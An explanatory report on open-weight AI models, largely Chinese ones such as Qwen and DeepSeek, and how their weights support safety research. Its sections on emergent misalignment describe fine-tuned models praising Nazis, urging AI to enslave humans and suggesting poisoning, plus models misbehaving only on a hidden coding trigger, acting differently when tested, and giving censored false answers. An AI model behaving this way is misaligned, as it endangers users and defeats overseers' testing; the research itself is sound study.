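# Open-weight AI models from outside the United States: their effect on safety research and on the debate over releasing weights

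## What open weights are and who releases them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. People with enough hardware can then run the model on their own machines and change how it behaves. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers use their strongest models only through their own services, without releasing the weights, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Since 2025, most of the strongest downloadable models have come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Open weights matter to safety researchers, who need them for much of their work, and to governments, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

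### Weights and training

A large language model takes in text as short pieces called tokens and computes which token is likely to come next. The program that does this is fairly short. Nearly everything the model can do depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that the program multiplies and adds to turn the input into a prediction. The weights start out random. The developer then runs a huge amount of text through the model, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better.

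Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions and refuses very little. The developer then trains it further, using example conversations and rewards for good answers, to turn it into an assistant and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Some developers publish both versions, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.

Researchers usually measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it used. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Many large models now use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a small part of the network, so only the parameters active for each token count. Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each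 token. Training a model like that on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 32 billion × 10 trillion operations, or roughly 2 × 10²⁴. Compute is also relevant to why Chinese companies publish weights at all, because the United States restricts which chips China can buy.

### What changes when the weights are public

Customers of a closed model send requests through an API, the interface that connects their software to the developer's servers. The developer can monitor those requests, ban a customer, add a filter, quickly replace the model with a corrected version, or shut it off.

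When someone downloads the weights, all of this passes to them. They can run the model without anybody else seeing what they ask, copy it and share it, and record what the network computes on its way to an answer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training run did. Fine-tuning can improve a model's performance. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official releases with versions that other people had fine-tuned from them. The best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard benchmarks, with the largest advantage among small models. Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing requests.

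The developer cannot monitor, patch or withdraw copies of the weights that people have downloaded. For example, the French company Mistral AI lists *Mistral Large 3* (2025) in its documentation as deprecated from 31 October 2026 and sends users to its successor. This steers new customers elsewhere but does not affect existing downloads. If someone finds a flaw in the model next year, Mistral can publish a fix but cannot make people install it.

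Being able to download a model doesn't mean being able to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, has about 2.8 trillion parameters. At the usual two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes. Compressing them to half a byte each still leaves 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold. Some large models need less hardware. Meta's Muse Spark runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. But many people who use an open-weight model will do so through someone else's server. If the developer runs that server, it sees their data just as it would with a closed model.

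### Degrees of openness

The most useful single account of the Chinese releases is *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a December brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI and its DigiChina project. It treats openness as a gradient. At one end are models that nobody outside the company can use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is closed but slightly more open than those, since anyone can pay to send it requests.

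DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model. DeepSeek published its weights, architecture and code along with a technical report, but not its training data. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is fully open because the institute also releases the training data and training code. Scientists can study what R1 does, but they can't search its training data for the passages that led to a given behavior, or check whether the data included a test question. They can do both with OLMo, and a laboratory with enough chips could repeat the training with changes.

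Companies and newspapers often call open-weight models "open source", which annoys people who think the phrase should mean that the data and training code are public. Even People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an admiring article from the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, explains that for AI models the term mostly means open weights. The same is true in Europe, where the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records downloadable weights but no information about the training data.

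Open-weight models also differ in their licences, which can restrict what people do with the published weights. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese developers were loosening their terms. In 2024, Alibaba limited two sizes of Qwen 2.5 to research, and DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of its V3 model. In 2025, both moved to standard licences that allow nearly any use. The trend has since partly reversed for the largest models. The 2026 terms below come from news.at's *Mistral Large 4* and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

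| Model | Weights published | Parameters (active per token) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | MIT: almost no conditions |
| Qwen3, largest version | April 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | Apache 2.0: almost no conditions, and covers patents |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Modified MIT: very large commercial products must credit the model |
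| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion (41 billion) | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | about 1 trillion (52 billion) | Mistral's own: anyone offering the model to others as a service needs a commercial licence |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Moonshot's own: credit rule as for K2, and hosts earning over $20 million a year need an agreement |

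### From Llama to Kimi

For a while, the leading developer of open-weight models was an American company, Meta, which launched its Llama models in 2023. By March 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was claiming a billion downloads, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. OpenAI had not released the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, as Meinhardt and colleagues recount, though Alibaba had its own Qwen series from April 2023.

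On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Few people outside the field had heard of the company, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund. Nvidia then suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. According to the Stanford account, users liked R1 because it was free, cheap to run and good enough, not because it was the best model for every purpose.

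DeepSeek also published a set of smaller models alongside R1. It made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer collects a strong model's answers, ideally with the reasoning written out, and trains a weaker model to produce the same text. DeepSeek trained existing Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on R1's answers, and they learned much of R1's way of reasoning.

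The dispute over distillation concerns companies that may have distilled someone else's closed model through its API, not companies that distil their own. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) noted. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes a wide belief that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to distillation, which several of them deny. The public evidence is often indirect. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, its scores on popular benchmarks were close to those of the best US models, but its cyber and mathematical skills were far behind. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggested that distillation could explain the gap. A developer's choice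 of training data can also produce such a gap. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot says it deliberately removed cybersecurity data from the training set.

Other Chinese developers quickly followed DeepSeek. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 came out in July. The startup MiniMax also released open models, as did the phone maker Xiaomi with MiMo. Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 series in June, although its chief executive had been one of China's most vocal defenders of closed models. By 4 December 2025, 22 open models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers and vote. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that people can game such leaderboards, but gaming probably doesn't explain all 22 rankings.

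That best American model was gpt-oss-120b, one of two open-weight models that OpenAI had released in August 2025. Meta, meanwhile, was moving away from open weights. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI division, without releasing the weights. Fortune (2026) called it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because only selected partners could get API access, through a private preview.

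The closed period lasted about four months. In August Meta released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 licence, and Zuckerberg published a long essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Fortune (2026) reported that he presented open weights as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot and asked Washington for support. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* gave a more commercial explanation, that running costs had surged and business customers wanted control of their models. On 15 October Meta published weights for an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark. It had announced a newer closed model only days before, according to TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı*. Meta is therefore releasing open weights again, but not for its best model.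 OpenAI does much the same with gpt-oss. Nvidia also publishes weights for its Nemotron models, as does Google for its Gemma series.

Outside the United States and China, the main developer is Mistral. It released Mistral Large 4 through an API on 6 October 2026, promised the weights by the end of the month, and published them on the 29th. Mistral says the model scores higher than any other Western open-weight model on one widely used index, but acknowledges in its documentation that Chinese models score higher. In Switzerland, researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere developed Apertus, a fully open model, at a much smaller scale.

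### Why Chinese companies publish weights

Training a large model is expensive, so a firm needs a reason to give one away. Meinhardt and colleagues describe several motives, which apply to some firms more than others.

The most obvious commercial reason to release weights is to reach more potential customers. Alibaba is China's largest cloud provider, and people who build on Qwen may end up renting its servers. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model, which could bring Alibaba cloud customers from across Southeast Asia, according to one brief. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no comparable cloud business, so they work with partners. DeepSeek has also reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies, and at least 72 local governments were using them, according to a March 2025 report.

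Reputation is another reason to release weights, particularly for the researchers, who see an open release as a way to earn credibility with colleagues abroad. Open releases also encourage more open releases. Once several good models are free, a company that keeps a similar one closed has trouble explaining what customers are paying for. The Stanford paper describes this sort of pressure around the time Baidu changed course.

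The role of chips is less clear. Since October 2022, US export controls have kept the most powerful chips from Chinese buyers. The Stanford brief cites this mainly to explain why the models use mixture-of-experts designs, which get more out of limited hardware. The shortage could plausibly encourage openness too, since a company without enough chips to serve the whole world can publish its weights and let others supply the hardware.

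Jin and colleagues looked for a link by counting how often developers "forked" code repositories for language models, meaning they made a copy to work on. Around major US policy events, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 per repository for those associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. They call this an association. Forks also measure what programmers were using, which is only indirect evidence of why a company's management decided to publish. And Chinese policy favoured open technology well before 2022, so the controls can't be the only cause.

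Open weights help to hold prices down, since any company with servers can offer the same model and undercut the developer. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) put Kimi K3's API price at a third of that of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. The Decoder, looking at the same release, called the cost only slightly lower. The two reports can both be right if Kimi K3 uses more tokens to finish a task, which would offset part of its lower price per token. In November 2026, OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* listed prices per million output tokens of about $0.60 for DeepSeek, $2.50 for Tencent's Hy4 and $14 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was an old model by then.

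The Chinese government praised open source in its national AI plan of 2017, and its current case for openness is partly diplomatic. It contrasts China's openness with American export controls and closed models, and offers it to poorer countries as a fairer deal. Jin and colleagues record that Xi Jinping called for encouraging open-source development at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. But Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that the government was the main cause of China's open releases. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before its success, and its founder was invited to a symposium with the premier only after V3 had drawn attention. Most official help for open models has gone into favourable conditions, such as trained engineers and computing infrastructure, and less into direct subsidies. Meinhardt and colleagues also don't think the support is guaranteed,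 since a serious accident or a security scare could turn the government against open releases. The government has since drafted export rules that bear on them.

The brief left open whether any of this makes money, and found that Chinese developers still depended on steering users of free models towards other things they could sell. A year later, investors are hopeful. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reported that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026. MiniMax's shares rose by more than 40 percent at one point on 4 December, the day after it presented its M4 model and said it planned to release the weights, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. However, fundraising and a rise in share price are little evidence of profit.

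How the companies treat their best models is probably better evidence, and Alibaba's commitment to open weights looks doubtful by that measure. In August 2026 it announced that it would open the weights of a model from its top "Max" line for the first time. In November it launched the next one, Qwen4-Max Preview, by monthly subscription only and with no stated plan to open it. In early December it published the weights of a far smaller Qwen4 model instead. Moonshot still opens its strongest model but now wants an agreement with the larger companies that host it, apparently because a good share of the income from a model with free weights goes to whoever owns the servers.

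## What safety researchers can do with weights

One common argument for publishing weights is that safety research depends on them. It has four premises:

1. Some important safety methods need white-box access, which means access to a model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers.
2. Published weights give this access to people outside the developers.
3. What researchers learn from open models also holds for the systems that matter most, including closed ones.
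4. Developers and regulators use what the researchers learn.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) agree that open weights allow more open research and testing. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, which let outsiders study a model close to the frontier. But most of their paper is about how hard such models are to control, so they clearly don't think the research benefit settles the debate over releasing weights. Researchers have recently written a good deal about whether safety research methods need white-box access and whether outsiders really get it.

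### Levels of access

| Access | What a researcher can do | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Ask questions and count how often the model misbehaves | See how it arrived at an answer |
| Token probabilities | Calculate how likely an answer was, even a rare one | See the computation behind the probabilities |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model on new examples and watch its behaviour change | See what changed inside it |
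| Full weights | Record and alter internal activity, attack the safeguards, repeat an experiment on an identical copy | Trace a behaviour to the original training data |
| Weights, training data and training code | Search the data, change it and train again | Avoid the cost of the training |

Many studies need only a model's answers, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this has become more common and warns that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A method that reads the model's internal activity might catch the difference in behavior.

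Researchers who have a model's weights can calculate how likely it is to give a particular answer, even one so rare that it may not turn up in a thousand tries. A model picks each token at random according to a list of probabilities, and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the chance of the whole answer. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) used this method to compare how likely three versions of Qwen were to produce a reply in which the model wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it. Commercial APIs often don't provide enough information for this calculation, because they return only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each point in the model's own answer.

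With hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, the company trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy. The company keeps the weights, sees the examples, and can refuse to train on them.

Researchers who have a model's full weights can examine its internal computation. For every token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, recorded 4,096 of these numbers after each of the 94 layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Researchers can also test what activations do by changing them partway through and seeing whether the answer changes. They can try to remove the safeguards as an attacker would. They can also repeat someone else's experiment years later on the same file, whereas a closed model may become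 unavailable when its developer retires it.

### Training on insecure code

One of the best-known recent findings in safety research began with a closed model. In February 2025 Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with code that hackers could exploit, without mentioning the flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised the Nazis, said AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it gave clearly misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The team called the effect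 emergent misalignment.

Models trained on a smaller dataset of only 500 different examples showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. In one control, the assistant's code was identical but the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as testing a security scanner. Giordani notes that training on this version did not make the model misbehave more widely. The model therefore seems to have learned something from the apparent intent behind the code.

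Betley's team found the effect in GPT-4o using hosted fine-tuning and a list of questions, which counts against the claim that important methods need white-box access. But with hosted fine-tuning, the team could not see what had changed inside the model. They also found the effect in open models, most strongly in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and researchers outside OpenAI who wanted to study the internal changes had to use models like that one.

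To get a cleaner version of the effect, Turner and colleagues at Imperial College London built "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to show an unwanted behaviour so that people can study it. They replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Quanta Magazine reports that the resulting models gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time and were more coherent than the earlier ones.

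These models are easy to produce with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. LoRA leaves a large matrix of weights W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA (with a scaling factor on BA). If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. In the smallest version of LoRA, B is a single column and A is a single row, so there are only 10,000 numbers to train. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters by adding one BA term of this kind.

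Most universities can do work on this scale. For *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) in Lahore trained three copies of a small, 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Turner's medical, financial and sports data. They wanted to know whether the same parts of the network were responsible for the misalignment in each copy.

The researchers first took 50 questions, each with a good and a misaligned answer, and recorded the activations that each answer produced. They subtracted the average for the good answers from the average for the misaligned ones to get a direction, a pattern of change in the activations that goes with misalignment. They then tested attention heads, the small components that carry information from one token to another. In the original model, they replaced one head's output with the output of the same head in a misaligned copy, and measured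 how far the activations moved in the misaligned direction. They repeated this for 368 heads, using three misaligned copies. Three heads were among the five with the largest effect for all three copies.

Finally, they did the swap in reverse. They gave each misaligned copy the original outputs for its own top five heads and let it answer questions. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

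| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers were at least as coherent as before, so the swap did not simply break the model. The percentages are rough because the test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. An outsider could do the training and ask the questions through an ordinary commercial API, but could not do the rest of the experiment that way.

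Costa and Vicente fine-tuned both closed and open models on insecure code, but could examine only the open models' activations. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API, and two large Qwen models through Tinker, a hosted service for fine-tuning open models. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4.1's alignment score fell from 93 to 42 and Qwen3-235B's fell from 93 to 61, though the drops aren't strictly comparable because the two services use different training methods. They then had each model fill in a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. After the insecure-code training, all four models gave more extreme answers and contradicted themselves more often. Costa and Vicente suspected that the training had damaged the way the models represent characters, so they recorded Qwen3-235B's activations for 1,000 characters. The activations varied in fewer independent directions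 than before the training.

Researchers disagree about why the effect happens. Giordani thinks the fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. He found that the base model and the misaligned model were about equally likely to give the reply about killing humans, while the normal assistant was much less likely to. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared base and misaligned models on many more questions. The harmlessness scores of the base and misaligned models had a correlation of only about 0.3 and usually differed significantly, so a return to the base model's behavior is probably not the whole explanation.

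Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that they could partly predict the effect before any training. They measured how close the activations for a test question were to the average activations for the training examples. The closer they were, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were was −0.73, averaged over 12 combinations of model and data. They grouped the questions in batches of up to 20, so the prediction for a single question is probably weaker.

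Li and colleagues also compared the misaligned directions of models trained on different data, using a measure where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the fully open model OLMo, the medical and financial directions scored 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it behave worse. Haseeb and Tahir used three sets of bad advice, so the heads they found may be specific to bad advice rather than to misalignment in general.

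Some earlier results also depend on details such as the length of the answers used. Rao and colleagues at first found that 40 examples of good financial advice realigned a misaligned model, and that more bad advice did not misalign it again. Then they noticed that their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again.

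In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. The models trained on insecure code scored zero on average on the eight questions from the original experiment, but the new test showed that they had become more discriminatory, moving 18 percent of the way from their starting point to the worst possible score. Susceptibility varied widely between models.

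In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe another way standard tests can miss the problem. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. The model looked fine in the usual test but misbehaved when its instructions mentioned coding. They had already seen this in OpenAI's models, so hosted fine-tuning would have been enough to discover it. Open weights help most with this kind of checking by letting critics do it on the same model without asking its developer.

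### Sparse autoencoders on Qwen and DeepSeek

Activations are hard to read because a single number in the list usually has no single meaning. The same number may be high for legal language, for French and for sarcasm. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating these meanings. Researchers build one in five steps:

1. They run a large amount of text through the model and save the activations from one layer. Call the list for one token x.
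2. They train a small second network to turn x into a much longer list, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then to rebuild the original from it as x̂ = Vf + c.
3. The training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of the entries of f, so it penalises the network for using many of them at once. As a result, most of f is zero for any given token.
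4. They look at the passages that make each entry, or feature, highest. Often they have another language model write a label, such as "legal language".
5. They turn a feature up or down while the model is writing and see whether its behaviour changes in the way the label suggests.

The first and last steps need white-box access. OpenAI's researchers had this access to their company's models and used sparse autoencoders to study emergent misalignment in them. Costa and Vicente describe how these researchers found a feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the misalignment worse, and turning it down reduced it. Outside researchers could not have done this with GPT-4o because they lacked white-box access to it.

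Researchers can train sparse autoencoders on the activations of open models. The company Goodfire did this with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and Casper and colleagues cite its work as independent research that the model's release made possible. Saving activations can take a lot of storage, though. At two bytes per number, the 4,096 activations that Qwen3-235B produces at one layer take up about 8 kilobytes per token, so saving that layer's activations for a billion tokens would take about 8 terabytes.

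Sparse autoencoders don't always help. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried one on a model that was withholding facts. A few features seemed to reveal something extra, but most were tied to the specific words that triggered them. The researchers left the method out of their main results.

### Chinese censorship as a test bed

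To test a method for detecting hidden knowledge, researchers need a model that withholds information they already know. They usually train a model to withhold a particular fact (a "model organism"), but a secret that someone planted may be easier to find than one that arose naturally. Chinese models offer an alternative because their developers train them to avoid certain political subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When asked about these subjects, the models often refuse to answer or give false answers, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they must have learned at least some of the facts.

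Casademunt and colleagues had an OpenAI model write 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive subjects. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and the researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. To score the answers, they compiled more than 1,500 facts from another OpenAI model, which does not censor the subjects, and had a Google model check them.

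Several simple methods made Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen3 model more truthful, though none got rid of all the false answers. One was to put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the real question. Another was to drop the usual chat format and have the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" replies. For the smaller model, the best method was fine-tuning on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China. Given ten attempts per question, it then revealed 73 percent of the facts, up from 26 percent. The training examples did not contain those facts, so the model must already have learned them.

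The researchers also tried to detect false answers without changing the model. One method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the statement is false. They trained it on 306 pairs of examples. In each pair, the model makes the same statement twice, once after being told to be accurate and once after being told to be inaccurate. The other method was to show the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether the answer was accurate.

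Asking the model to check its own answers worked nearly as well as having an uncensored OpenAI model check them. The probe did worse than asking on Qwen3-32B and about equally well on the smaller model, though it took less compute. This counts against a strong version of the claim that safety research needs white-box access. But the censorship may be an easy case, because Casademunt and colleagues say the training behind it may be fairly weak, and even fine-tuning on ordinary conversations made the answers more truthful. A more deceptive model might also lie when asked to check its own answers, and a probe could then be more useful. Some of the prompting methods also need more than ordinary API access, since many closed services don't let customers drop the chat format.

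Other researchers have started to use the same test. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, includes politically censored questions. The test leaves out refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 reads each question and final answer, then labels the answer truthful or deceptive. This label can show that an answer is misleading, but not that the model had learned the truth. The occasional correct answers in Casademunt and colleagues' study are better evidence that a model has learned it.

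### Who can run the models

The hardware a researcher needs depends mainly on the size of the model. The weights of a model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 64 gigabytes. They fit on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which a university can rent by the hour. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters needs 1.2 terabytes even after compression to 4 bits each. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone need at least nine of them, one more than a standard server holds.

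Mixture-of-experts designs reduce computation but save little memory. Any part of the network may be used for the next token, so all of it has to stay loaded. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Compressing the weights saves memory but alters them slightly, which changes the activations that researchers want to study.

Training needs even more memory. Ordinary fine-tuning of every weight takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 512 gigabytes for the 32-billion-parameter model, because the computer also has to store corrections to the weights and running averages of those corrections. LoRA avoids most of this, which is one reason so many of these studies use it.

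Casademunt and colleagues deliberately chose two models that fit on one chip for their main tests. They also checked whether their results held for DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, but these were so large that the researchers skipped every method that required loading the model themselves, including probes and fine-tuning. They therefore studied these three models much as an API customer would, even though the weights were public.

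The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project based at Northeastern University in Boston with funding from the US National Science Foundation, runs large open models on its own chips for researchers to share. A researcher sends it a short program to read or change chosen activations. The service runs the program and returns the results, so the researcher needs little more than a laptop. Because the models' weights are open, the service doesn't need the developers' cooperation. However, its users are limited to the models it chooses to run and the computing time available.

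Tinker does something similar for training. Costa and Vicente used it to fine-tune Qwen3.5-397B, which had been too large for Casademunt and colleagues to train. But they looked at activations only in the smaller Qwen3-235B.

Published weights give outside researchers white-box access, but this access is cheap only for models with up to tens of billions of parameters. For the largest open models, researchers need a large budget or access to someone else's servers.

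### What a download leaves out

Giordani could compare a base model with its later versions only because Alibaba had published the base model of Qwen2.5-Coder. Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* points out that Alibaba did not publish the base models of Qwen3-32B or the largest Qwen3 model. Outside researchers studying censorship therefore can't see how Qwen3-32B answered questions about Tiananmen Square before Alibaba trained it to be an assistant, so they can't tell how much of its behaviour comes from that training and how much from the text it was first trained on.

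Missing training data is a wider problem. Domingues and colleagues took their test questions from published benchmarks and could not rule out that the questions were in the models' training data. Researchers also cannot search Qwen's training data for whatever connects insecure code with praise for Nazis. Retraining OLMo without such passages would be a much better test of a cause than anything researchers can do with finished weights, but it would cost far more.

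Casper and colleagues argue that developers should be open about their research, methods and evaluations as well as their weights. A company could be open about the first three even if it kept a model's weights closed.

### Studying closed models without releasing them

Critics of open release can reply that researchers don't need their own copy of a model to study it. Developers could let them examine closed models under agreed conditions, an arrangement known as structured access. This is technically possible, since users of the National Deep Inference Fabric already read and change the activations of models they have never downloaded. OpenAI or Anthropic could run similar software for approved researchers.

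Developers who let outside researchers study a model without releasing its weights would have to limit what those researchers could see, because detailed activations can reveal the weights. Suppose one step in the model multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers, x, by a matrix W to produce y = Wx. Someone who can read x and y for 4,096 linearly independent inputs can calculate every number in W. A developer could prevent this by sending back only summaries of the activations, or by having researchers work on its premises, but either would make the research slower and harder for others to check.

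Outsiders now have much more limited access to closed models. Betley's team and Costa and Vicente could fine-tune OpenAI's models through its API but could not inspect their internals. Some developers also give academics free credits, which lower the cost of research but don't expand what it can cover. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test some closed models before release under agreements with the developers, but university groups can't count on similar access.

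Under all these schemes, the developer decides who gets access and can end it. A researcher who wants to publish something embarrassing about a model may depend on the company that made it, which isn't a problem with a downloaded copy of Qwen. But good structured access would let researchers study the strongest closed models directly, instead of hoping that an open model from another company works the same way.

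## How much research rests on Chinese models, and whether its findings carry over

Giordani; Haseeb and Tahir; Rao and colleagues; Costa and Vicente; and Casademunt and colleagues all ran experiments on Alibaba's Qwen models. If much of safety research relies on Qwen, some of its findings may not hold for language models in general.

Popularity is how often researchers use a model, dependence is how hard the model would be to replace, and generality is whether results from it also hold for other models. Premise 3 of the argument for openness, that findings from open models hold for the systems that matter most, is a claim about generality, but most of the available numbers measure popularity.

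### Counting papers

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the full text of about 21 million scientific papers for the names of language models. A name alone proves little. "Solar" usually refers to the sun and only occasionally to a model called SOLAR, and a paper that mentions Llama may just be describing someone else's work. Dunivin therefore trained three classifiers to filter the results:

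1. The first checked whether an ambiguous name really referred to the language model.
2. The second read the surrounding passage and judged whether the paper's authors had used the model themselves, for example by training or testing it.
3. The third removed statements in which authors disclose that they used a chatbot to help write the paper.

About 340,000 papers contained a model's name, and roughly half of them passed the filters. Of these, 157,446 dated from January 2023 to June 2026. The classifier that detected model use matched labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, itself a Chinese model, about 89 percent of the time. Dunivin had first compared DeepSeek's labels with 150 hand-coded passages.

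Dunivin separates papers that use one model family from papers that use several. Authors who use one family have usually picked it as their tool, while those who use several are often comparing models and may include a family because readers expect to see it. The table shows the share of papers using each family in the first half of 2026.

| Family | Single-family papers | Multi-family papers |
|---|---|---|
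| GPT (closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

In 2023, 80.9 percent of papers that used a single model family used GPT. Researchers have since moved a long way towards open weights. In 2026, Chinese models made up 60.5 percent of the open-weight use in single-family papers, or about 27 percent of all single-family papers.

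Much of that use is in China. Dunivin estimated how likely a paper using only one model family was to use a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, adjusting for research field. The estimate was 37.1 percent for papers whose first or last author worked at a Chinese institution and 9.2 percent for papers with no visible link to China. The papers with no link to China were twice as likely to use a non-Chinese open-weight model, at 18.5 percent, as a Chinese one. For papers from Chinese institutions, the figure for non-Chinese open models, such as Llama and Gemma, was slightly lower, at 15.0 percent, which suggests that a general preference for openness does not explain their greater use of Chinese models.

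The split by affiliation is less reliable than the overall counts. Dunivin could find a country for the first or last author in only 39.5 percent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone, and the other papers may differ from these.

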